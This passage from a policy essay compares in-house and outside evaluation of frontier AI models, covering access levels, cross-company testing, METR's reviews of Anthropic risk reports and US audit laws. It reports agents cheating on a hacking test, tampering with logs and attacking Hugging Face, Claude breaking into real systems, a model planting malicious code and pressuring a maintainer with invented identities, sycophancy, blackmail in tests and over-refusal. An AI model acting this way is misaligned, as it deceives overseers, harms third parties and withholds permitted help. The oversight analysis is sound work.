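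Several differences between testing factories and testing AI models limit what AI developers and governments can conclude from it. A second team can check a pollution reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two teams that test a model for deception may disagree because they used different prompts or gave the model different tools, and neither has a true answer to check against. Random assignment is also more practical with hundreds of similar factories than with a handful of developers and evaluators that specialise in biology, hacking or deception.

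The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would have achieved without random assignment and repeat measurements. That makes it weak evidence for a fund that paid evaluators but never checked their work. METR already takes no fees, which removes one of the incentives that the Gujarat reform changed, but developers still choose their evaluator. There is no sign that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, so a similar reform would have less fraud to remove.

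The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI testing. Gujarat's regulator could punish or even close a factory, so owners had a reason to clean up once auditors told the truth. An AI developer can often release a model despite an honest but unwelcome report. Paying evaluators differently might therefore make reports more accurate without making models much safer, unless someone has the power to act on the reports.

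## How outside evaluators compare with in-house teams

A test result makes a model safer only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and in-house teams work closer to such people than outside evaluators do. They can test a model throughout its training and ask for a fix or a delay while there is still time. They also supply most of the evidence the public sees, including 68 per cent of the evaluations cited in system cards, but they work for the company they may need to criticise.

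### Incentives inside and outside

| | In-house team | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Usually unreleased models, training records and the colleagues who built them | Whatever the agreement allows |
| **Time** | From early in training until after release | From a few days to several months |
| **Skill** | Knows the company's models and tools well | Often knows one kind of danger well, and can compare developers |
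| **Independence** | Draws a salary from the developer and often owns its shares | Needs the developer for future access, and sometimes for fees |
| **Freedom to publish** | Needs the employer's permission | Needs permission under some agreements but not others |
| **Exposure to pressure** | Managers can overrule or dismiss its members | The developer can decline to invite it back |

Shares give employees a reason to avoid both disasters and delays, but the two reasons aren't equally strong. If an employee owns $2 million of shares and postponing a launch would lower the company's value by 1 per cent, the delay would cost the employee $20,000. If the delay also removed a risk of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, the employee would gain financially only if that risk was above 1 per cent. An employee who thought only of the shares would therefore launch with a 0.5 per cent chance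 of disaster, even if the disaster would also hurt millions of people who own no shares.

Employees who object too strongly can lose their jobs or feel they have to leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the Astra system card, resigned the same week OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Resigning let Robinson speak freely, but OpenAI's team lost someone willing to object.

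Outside evaluators don't risk a salary or shares from the developer, though they may have other ties to it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In accounting, having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest.

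SE Gyges's complaint came a month before METR and Anthropic announced their terms. Those terms let METR dispute redactions in public, which addresses part of the complaint, but METR still can't stop a release. Social ties between outside evaluators and in-house teams also make them more likely to share blind spots.

Outside evaluators are short of staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. An in-house team has the same documents to read, but it has usually followed the work from the start and knows which ones are important.

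### Levels of access

People often call an evaluator's access "deep" or "limited" without saying what it includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combine these into three levels, which they think correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice.

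| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1 (black-box)** | Send queries; read answers and chains of thought; try checkpoints and versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, the topics in its training, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
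| **AL2 (grey-box)** | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and see how probable the model considered each word | Also how the developer ran its tests and configured the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| **AL3 (white-box)** | Also inspect and change the calculations inside the model | Also full internal test reports, the make-up of the training data, and the rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the results |

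Grey-box access helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probability of each word can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Developers are reluctant to share these probabilities because people can use them to infer details of the model's size and design.

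More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator who has the full training data but can only query the model would struggle to find a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Similarly, an evaluator with five days won't have time to read thousands of pages of records.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the leading developers could already offer AL2 safely, because evaluators can use it through an API. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Goodfire's November agreement to study the internals of OpenAI's models during training is a step toward such testing.

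The levels are useful for comparing tests of dangerous abilities, but they don't cover conversations with employees or access to internal messages. An evaluator with full AL3 access could still be unaware that the in-house team had argued against the release.

### From no access to short access to a mixture

In 2024 critics mainly complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but critics found little sign that it had received special access to a new model since then.

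By 2025, evaluators were getting access to models but little time to test them. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the British institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests, but they seldom have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

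Neither complaint applies to the best access available in 2026. Four developers took part in METR's joint assessment between 16 February and 16 March. METR later spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months. METR (2026) now favours regular assessments of a whole company over tests tied to each release.

Developers have mostly kept the short, hurried tests before launch, such as SecureBio's four days with Astra, and added longer engagements for a few trusted organisations. Longer tests also have a drawback, because the developer may change the model while they are running and release a version the evaluator never examined. An in-house team can more easily repeat its tests on the final version.

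### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. Each company was an outside evaluator with the skills of an in-house team. They tested models that were already public through the ordinary API, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August to avoid misunderstandings.

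*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the work. Anthropic used a version of Claude to hold long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two of its own. Another copy of Claude scored the results, almost always with no indication of which model was being tested.

They found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most tests, though it refused harmless requests more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with misuse. When the test instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs and on planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with or flattering users too readily, and some eventually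 encouraged users who seemed delusional.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which reduced false answers but also made them less useful.

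Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models was not new to the companies. OpenAI wrote that its internal testing had already found its reasoning models to be more robust, and that it was already working on misuse and sycophancy. But Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing and strange quasi-spiritual behaviour covered areas that OpenAI had not prioritised. Anthropic had already seen its own models whistleblow and resort to blackmail in artificial scenarios, but it credited OpenAI with new evidence on robustness and how well its models follow instructions.

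Neither company published a list of known faults before it saw the other's results, so outsiders can't check how much each knew beforehand. If the companies repeat the exercise, each could first give a sealed list to someone both trust.

The exchange also illustrates how much familiarity with a model helps evaluators. Bowman and colleagues used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations. Often a model wrote that it would use a tool and then stopped. Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed the models' private reasoning, and left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the software. OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes in one jailbreak test, and once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3.

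The teams were highly skilled, so their difficulties came mainly from working with unfamiliar models and having limited access. Independent evaluators with fewer engineers are likely to have the same difficulties. These difficulties support the developers' claim that their own staff are better at drawing out what a model can do, but they are also a reason to give outside evaluators more technical help.

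Competing developers that test each other's models have a commercial reason to find fault, but Anthropic reported that a rival's model often did better than its own. Bowman and colleagues expected these exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought developers could reach more people by publishing their tests for others to use. However, later models may be trained on published tests.

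### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports offer a closer comparison, because the in-house team writes out its argument and METR then judges it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking harmful actions on their own that could contribute to a catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report. METR also reviewed it and agreed with the conclusion.

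For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of the in-house review and interviews with staff. The draft helped METR check the reasoning, but because METR had seen it, the two reviews were not independent. If the in-house reviewers had overlooked a problem, METR would have had less reason to look for it.

METR was more critical of the February 2026 report, finding a gap in an argument that Anthropic had considered ready to publish. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because the evidence from a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak. METR (2026) then published an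 updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

METR had very different amounts of access when it reviewed two sections of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication review.

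METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, as the company concluded, but its reasons were different. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment (pursuing aims the developer did not intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harm. METR relied mainly on the first claim. It attributed the low risk to the models' limited ability to do great harm, rather than to alignment training or safeguards.

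This disagreement matters little for July's models but a great deal for later ones, because good alignment training might keep a stronger model safe, while a lack of ability no longer protects anyone once the next model has that ability. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

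The in-house team had considered these problems. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and that they recognise tests more often than it believes. METR gave such doubts more weight. But all of METR's information came from a report written by the team it was checking, so it could criticise the evidence in the report but could not know what had been left out.

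METR had far more access for the section on AI speeding up research, which it reviewed as part of its 11-week study of Anthropic. It again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

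In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two estimates are compatible. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist that summer, had separately predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. These experienced outsiders had underestimated the speed-up until they saw the company's data.

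### Investigating incidents

Three investigators from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI to study the attack on Hugging Face. They reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be in separate environments, used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on all the tasks in a hacking test called ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

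OpenAI's staff already knew about the attack and revealed key details at Black Hat, a security conference, about a week after the outsiders began work. The outsiders' main contribution was an independent account of how and why the agents had cooperated. OpenAI has not published a full list of what its own team had already found, so readers can't tell how much of that account was new to the company.

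The investigation's scope is also open to question. OpenAI defined the incident as covering 7 to 13 July, while the investigators' report covers 26 June to 13 July. Agents may behave suspiciously well before an attack, so a developer that sets the dates can unintentionally exclude the attack's causes. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for further-reaching investigations, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, which makes a six-day inquiry look preliminary.

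Anthropic discovered a gap in its own investigation while preparing for an outside one. In July 2026, it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

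METR didn't discover the fourth incident, and Anthropic might eventually have found it anyway. But having to hand over complete records gave the company a reason to check whether they were complete. METR's investigation of the four incidents was to last eight weeks, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026).

Outside evaluators can also cause incidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet while it was told it was in a simulation. In a separate test by the British institute that July, Claude Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented identities to pressure the person who ran the project.

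The institute and Anthropic both analysed this incident, and Kumari summarises their results in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The institute found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that other models attempted similar attacks in simulations. Anthropic restarted the model many times from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of these runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

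The two analyses complement each other. The institute's suggests that the problem isn't confined to one model, while Anthropic's suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to it. Both teams had a stake in the findings, since Anthropic had built the model and the institute had run the test that reached a real person.

### Tests that outsiders can't easily run

Developers argue that some tests require computing power and expertise that few outsiders have. OpenAI's main example is its "worst-case fine-tuning" of gpt-oss, in which it trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as it could. It did this to find out whether a malicious user could train the model to reach the "High" level of biological or hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

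OpenAI had outside assessors review its experimental method over several weeks, and gave them the model's test transcripts and details of the training. It argues that this was more useful than asking them to attempt a weaker version of the experiment, and would like to use such reviews wherever outsiders lack the equipment or no outside test exists.

When only a large developer can afford an experiment, there is a good argument for having the developer run it and outsiders review it. If an evaluator with a hundredth of the computing power failed to make the model dangerous, that would reveal little about what a well-funded attacker could do. Reviewers can catch mistakes in the design before the developer runs the final version. A review after release would come too late for gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

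But reviewers depend on the developer's effort and honesty. If the in-house team chose poor training data or stopped too early, the model would look safer than it is, and the transcripts might not reveal why. The developer could reduce this problem by letting reviewers choose some of the training data and some of the experiments its staff run. It could also lend reviewers computing power. The AL2 level already includes training a model further through an API, and OpenAI has offered this for some commercial models, so a lack of equipment is a weaker excuse for running smaller experiments.

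### The comparisons nobody has published

These cases don't show which kind of team is better at finding dangerous faults. Each company in the 2025 exchange used its own tests, METR read Anthropic's argument before judging it, and OpenAI's staff knew about the Hugging Face attack before the outsiders arrived. No published comparison has had an in-house team and an outside team test the same unreleased model, with the same access and time, before either saw the other's results.

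Comparing the two teams' lists of faults could give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the in-house team found 20 faults, the outsiders found 15, and 10 were on both lists. The outsiders found half of the in-house team's faults. If they also found half of all the faults, the model has about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

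The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to look in the same places, which is likely when they use the same methods and have friends in common. To check for this, a third group could secretly train several faults into a copy of the model and count how many each team caught. Because the third group would know which faults it had planted, it could also measure how often each team gave false reassurance. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so a team that caught most of them might still miss real ones.

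A second comparison would keep the same evaluator and vary its access. The evaluator could test a model through an API for five days, write down its conclusions, and then continue for a month with internal records and staff interviews. If its conclusions rarely changed, developers would have a better case for offering only the five-day API test. METR's surprise at the pace of Anthropic's research suggests that the conclusions would sometimes change a great deal.

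Even a perfect test of how well each kind of team finds faults would not show what developers do about them. An in-house team might find twice as many faults as an outside one and still protect the public less, if the company ignored its warnings and nobody outside heard about them. Developers seldom publish the warnings their own staff raised before a release, or what managers did in response. They could publish how many serious concerns each kind of team raised before a release, how many were fixed in time, and how many the company decided to accept.

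## What enforces good conduct

A developer or evaluator that breaks a promise can lose a working relationship, face a lawsuit or, in a few cases, pay a fine. Losing the relationship is usually the most serious threat at present, and evaluators have much more to fear from it than developers do.

### Reputation in a small field

There are only a few dozen external evaluators and a handful of leading developers, so news of a proven leak would soon reach everyone an evaluator might want to work with. Economists model this pressure as a repeated game, in which two parties deal with each other many times and either can punish a betrayal by refusing to deal again. The dollar figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

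Suppose early access to a developer's models is worth $1 million a year to an evaluator, because it attracts donors and staff. The evaluator could make $3 million once by breaking a confidence, for example by selling what it knows to a rival. It values a benefit next year at 80 per cent of the same benefit now, partly because the relationship might end anyway. If the developer found out and ended its access for good, the evaluator would lose $0.8 million for the first year, $0.64 million for the second and so on, a total of $4 million. In general, if access is worth B a year and the discount factor is δ (here 0.8), the loss is δB/(1 − δ). The evaluator keeps the secret if that loss exceeds the gain, as it does here.

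But leaks are hard to trace. If the developer had only an even chance of finding out, the expected loss would be $2 million and the betrayal would be profitable. The chance would have to be above 75 per cent to deter the evaluator. If the evaluator worked with three such developers and all of them would drop it if the leak were discovered, it would stand to lose $12 million, and a chance above 25 per cent would be enough. Developers' secrets are therefore much safer when developers tell each other about leaks.

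A developer can also use the same threat against honest criticism. An evaluator could lose the same $4 million for publishing an unwelcome finding that it had every right to publish. METR and Redwood felt a related pressure when they wrote their Hugging Face report.

### Why developers have less to lose

Suppose an evaluator's work is worth $1 million a year to a developer, and the developer could gain $3 million by breaking its promise not to train a model on the evaluator's private questions. If nobody could replace the evaluator, losing it would cost the developer $4 million in total, so the developer would keep its promise. But if another evaluator could supply 90 per cent of the value, the developer would lose only $100,000 a year, or $400,000 in total, which is less than it would gain by breaking the promise.

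| After the developer breaks its promise | Developer's loss | Is it deterred? |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can replace the evaluator** | $4 million | Yes |
| **A replacement worth 90 per cent as much starts at once** | $0.4 million | No |
| **The same replacement starts after a year's gap** | $1.1 million | No |
| **Every evaluator refuses to work with the developer** | $4 million | Yes |
| **A replacement starts at once, but publicity costs the developer $3 million in lost trust** | $3.4 million | Yes |

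All five rows assume that the evaluator finds out, which is optimistic when the evidence is in the developer's training data.

Evaluators could make themselves harder to replace by adopting shared standards and refusing to work with any developer that broke them. But each evaluator would have an incentive to abandon the boycott, because the first to do so would get the access that the others gave up. A boycott agreed among competitors could also break US antitrust law.

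Public disclosure needs only one willing evaluator. SecureBio used a mild form of it when it disclosed that it had lost a day on Astra. But an evaluator needs the right to disclose. OpenAI's supplier terms make the agreement itself confidential, so an evaluator that accused OpenAI of breaking a promise might have to breach that confidentiality. A clause letting either side publicly describe the other's breach would fix this and place very little burden on an honest developer.

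The example probably understates how much developers need the best-known evaluators. Few organisations have METR's reputation, and its resignation from a project would attract attention. A newer evaluator on Anthropic's lowest tier of access has much less protection.

### What contracts add

When one party breaches a contract, the other can usually end the agreement, claim damages, or ask a court to order the breach to stop. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 set out the evaluator's duties but no specific remedies.

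A developer can also withdraw access immediately, without going to court. Damages offer limited protection because evaluators are small. If a leaked training method cost a developer $200 million and the evaluator had $10 million, the developer could recover at most 5 per cent of its loss.

Better detection may deter leaks more than larger penalties would. Charnock and colleagues, who consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as agreed rules of engagement, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files an evaluator opened. If such measures raised the chance of catching the tempted evaluator from 50 to 80 per cent, its expected loss would rise from $2 million to $3.2 million, and the leak would no longer be profitable.

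An evaluator with a complaint is in a weaker position. Suppose a developer trained a model on 200 of the evaluator's secret questions, which had cost $1,000 each to write. The evaluator's most obvious loss is $200,000, which could easily be less than its legal bill. It would also have to prove what the developer did, even if the contract fixed the compensation in advance. The evaluator could also stop work or use a dispute procedure, such as the one in Transluce's pilot. Suing would probably end the relationship, so an evaluator that depends on access is unlikely to sue.

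Developers can discipline their own staff. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) gives examples of misconduct, including unauthorised disclosure to third parties, mishandling restricted data and "using non-approved communication channels". The last example could cover even a harmless message on Signal, which is relevant to the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn.

The policy's examples don't include misusing an evaluator's test questions. The list isn't exhaustive, so OpenAI could still punish an employee who did it. But if the company had ordered or welcomed the misuse, it would have little reason to investigate.

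### The law on outside evaluation

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with it. Signatories promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues explain, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code doesn't specify what each requires. A breach is therefore hard to identify. If a developer refused to let an evaluator examine a model's internal calculations, the evaluator could object that the state of the art required this access, and the developer could reply that it had followed best practice. The European Commission can fine developers that break the Act, but an evaluator can't force it to.

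California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to involve any. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

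SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule by presenting a four-day test for biological weapons as a thorough independent review, but probably not by making a misleading claim about how often its model flatters users. When a developer redacts a document that the law requires, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows. This makes a form of meta-transparency a legal requirement for the developer's documents, but not for a separate report by the evaluator.

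Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose for both California and the European code. It commits the company to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the code. However, the framework does not require OpenAI to consult outside experts. OpenAI "may" seek their input, and those experts "may" include independent evaluators.

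Only California's attorney general can seek the fines, which can be up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law classes as large.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like California, New York requires large developers to describe how they use third parties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits that had been in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). They also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million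 for the first offence and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking.

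Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions. The report must name the people involved, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The Act meets several of the critics' demands, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The audit checks compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, disclosure and honest statements, but the auditor doesn't have to test a model. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit by following it.

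The fines match New York's. A first fine can't exceed $1 million, but later violations can bring fines of up to $3 million each. Brundage and colleagues thought an audit lasting several months would cost at least $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money might save nothing by obeying in the first year. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that leaks a secret or writes a careless report.

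### Rules for the auditors themselves

A California law enacted in September 2026 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before being removed, the auditor gets a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem.

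Registered auditors can't check their own work, or use anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Bak-Coleman criticised a case at METR in which a member of the team reviewing Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. The law would have prohibited this if the review had been a covered audit. But it covers only audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so most pre-deployment evaluations probably fall outside it.

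Legislators removed two protections from the bill before passing it. One would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it, and the other would have restricted auditors' disclosure of confidential information. A developer whose auditor leaks such information must therefore still rely mainly on its contract and trade-secret law.

Other states are trying or considering independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut will approve up to five in a pilot, and that companies that pass their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia is studying the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for these organisations, which the state could revoke if one lost its independence.

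### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires outside evaluation of advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues list two proposals that were still pending in October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also proposes assessments twice a year, with CAISI as the main licensing body.

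The June draft would protect these organisations from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. An evaluator could publish an honest but damaging finding without fear of being sued. But if the immunity covered breaches of confidence, a developer couldn't sue an evaluator that carelessly leaked the developer's secrets. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, which might include the law behind Illinois's audits, depending on the draft's final wording.

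### Who can safely speak up

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and can't use a contract to prevent such reports. They can sue and recover legal fees. Once an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure reporting channel but considers the protections inadequate overall.

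The protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not outside evaluators. An engineer who tells METR that a monitoring system doesn't work therefore can't rely on this section, even if the same warning to a manager would be protected.

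Starting in January 2027, Illinois will offer whistleblowers somewhat more protection. Its new Act has a similar list of who may receive disclosures, but it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. That amendment doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure, so it could cover a conversation with an evaluator. It may be little help to employees who work outside Illinois, such as those in San Francisco. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

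None of these state AI laws protects an external evaluator who reports a developer. Evaluators can report critical safety incidents through channels open to the public in California, and soon in Illinois, but the definition of an incident mostly covers actual harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour, which is where an evaluator is most likely to see it. The bans on silencing people by contract don't cover evaluators either. The exception in OpenAI's researcher terms for disclosures that a law or court compels doesn't cover voluntary reports.

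The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives evaluators some protection. Under the act, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for reporting a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation, and it doesn't stop the developer from withdrawing access.

OpenAI's own policy is broader. It bans retaliation against anyone "providing services to OpenAI" who raises a concern in good faith, and lets them go to outside authorities without telling the company first. A paid evaluator probably qualifies. METR's status is less clear, since it takes no money and may not count as providing a service. An annex for the European Union extends protection to contractors and suppliers where the EU's whistleblower directive requires it. That protection can also cover public disclosure, for example when the danger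 is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time.

### Sanctions and gaps

Two kinds of misconduct in the table, suppressing a finding and punishing an employee who talks, make the others harder to discover. The table includes free riding only where it misleads readers, because a developer breaks no rule by benefiting from tests that charities fund.

| Misconduct | Norm | Contract clause | Law | Gap |
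|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer presents a light test as a full one** | Evaluators disclose time and access under AEF-1 | Evaluator checks the system card's summary | California bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk; Illinois will from 2027 | Vague claims and lesser risks |
| **Evaluator presents the developer's results as its own** | Disclosure of methods | Agreed scope of work | California's rules for registered auditors, from 2029 | Most pre-deployment evaluations |
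| **Developer publishes the evaluator's result first** | Joint publication and credit | Embargo that binds both sides | None, unless the claim is misleading | Many agreements may bind only the evaluator |
| **Evaluator publishes early** | Respect for agreed dates | Non-disclosure agreement | Trade-secret law, if a secret is involved | Small evaluators can't pay large damages |
| **Developer trains on private test questions** | Keeping test sets private | Ban on training, with fixed compensation | Trade-secret law may apply | Proof is in the developer's records |
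| **Evaluator passes secrets to a rival** | Cooling-off periods | Non-disclosure agreement and audit trail | Trade-secret law | Leaks are hard to trace |
| **Developer suppresses an unwelcome finding** | Meta-transparency | Right to publish, or at least to disclose the refusal | Illinois requires publication of annual audits, from 2028 | Reports on individual models before release |
| **Developer punishes an employee for talking to an evaluator** | Company policies against retaliation | Approved list of contacts | Illinois may cover reports of violations, from 2027 | California's AI law doesn't list evaluators as recipients |
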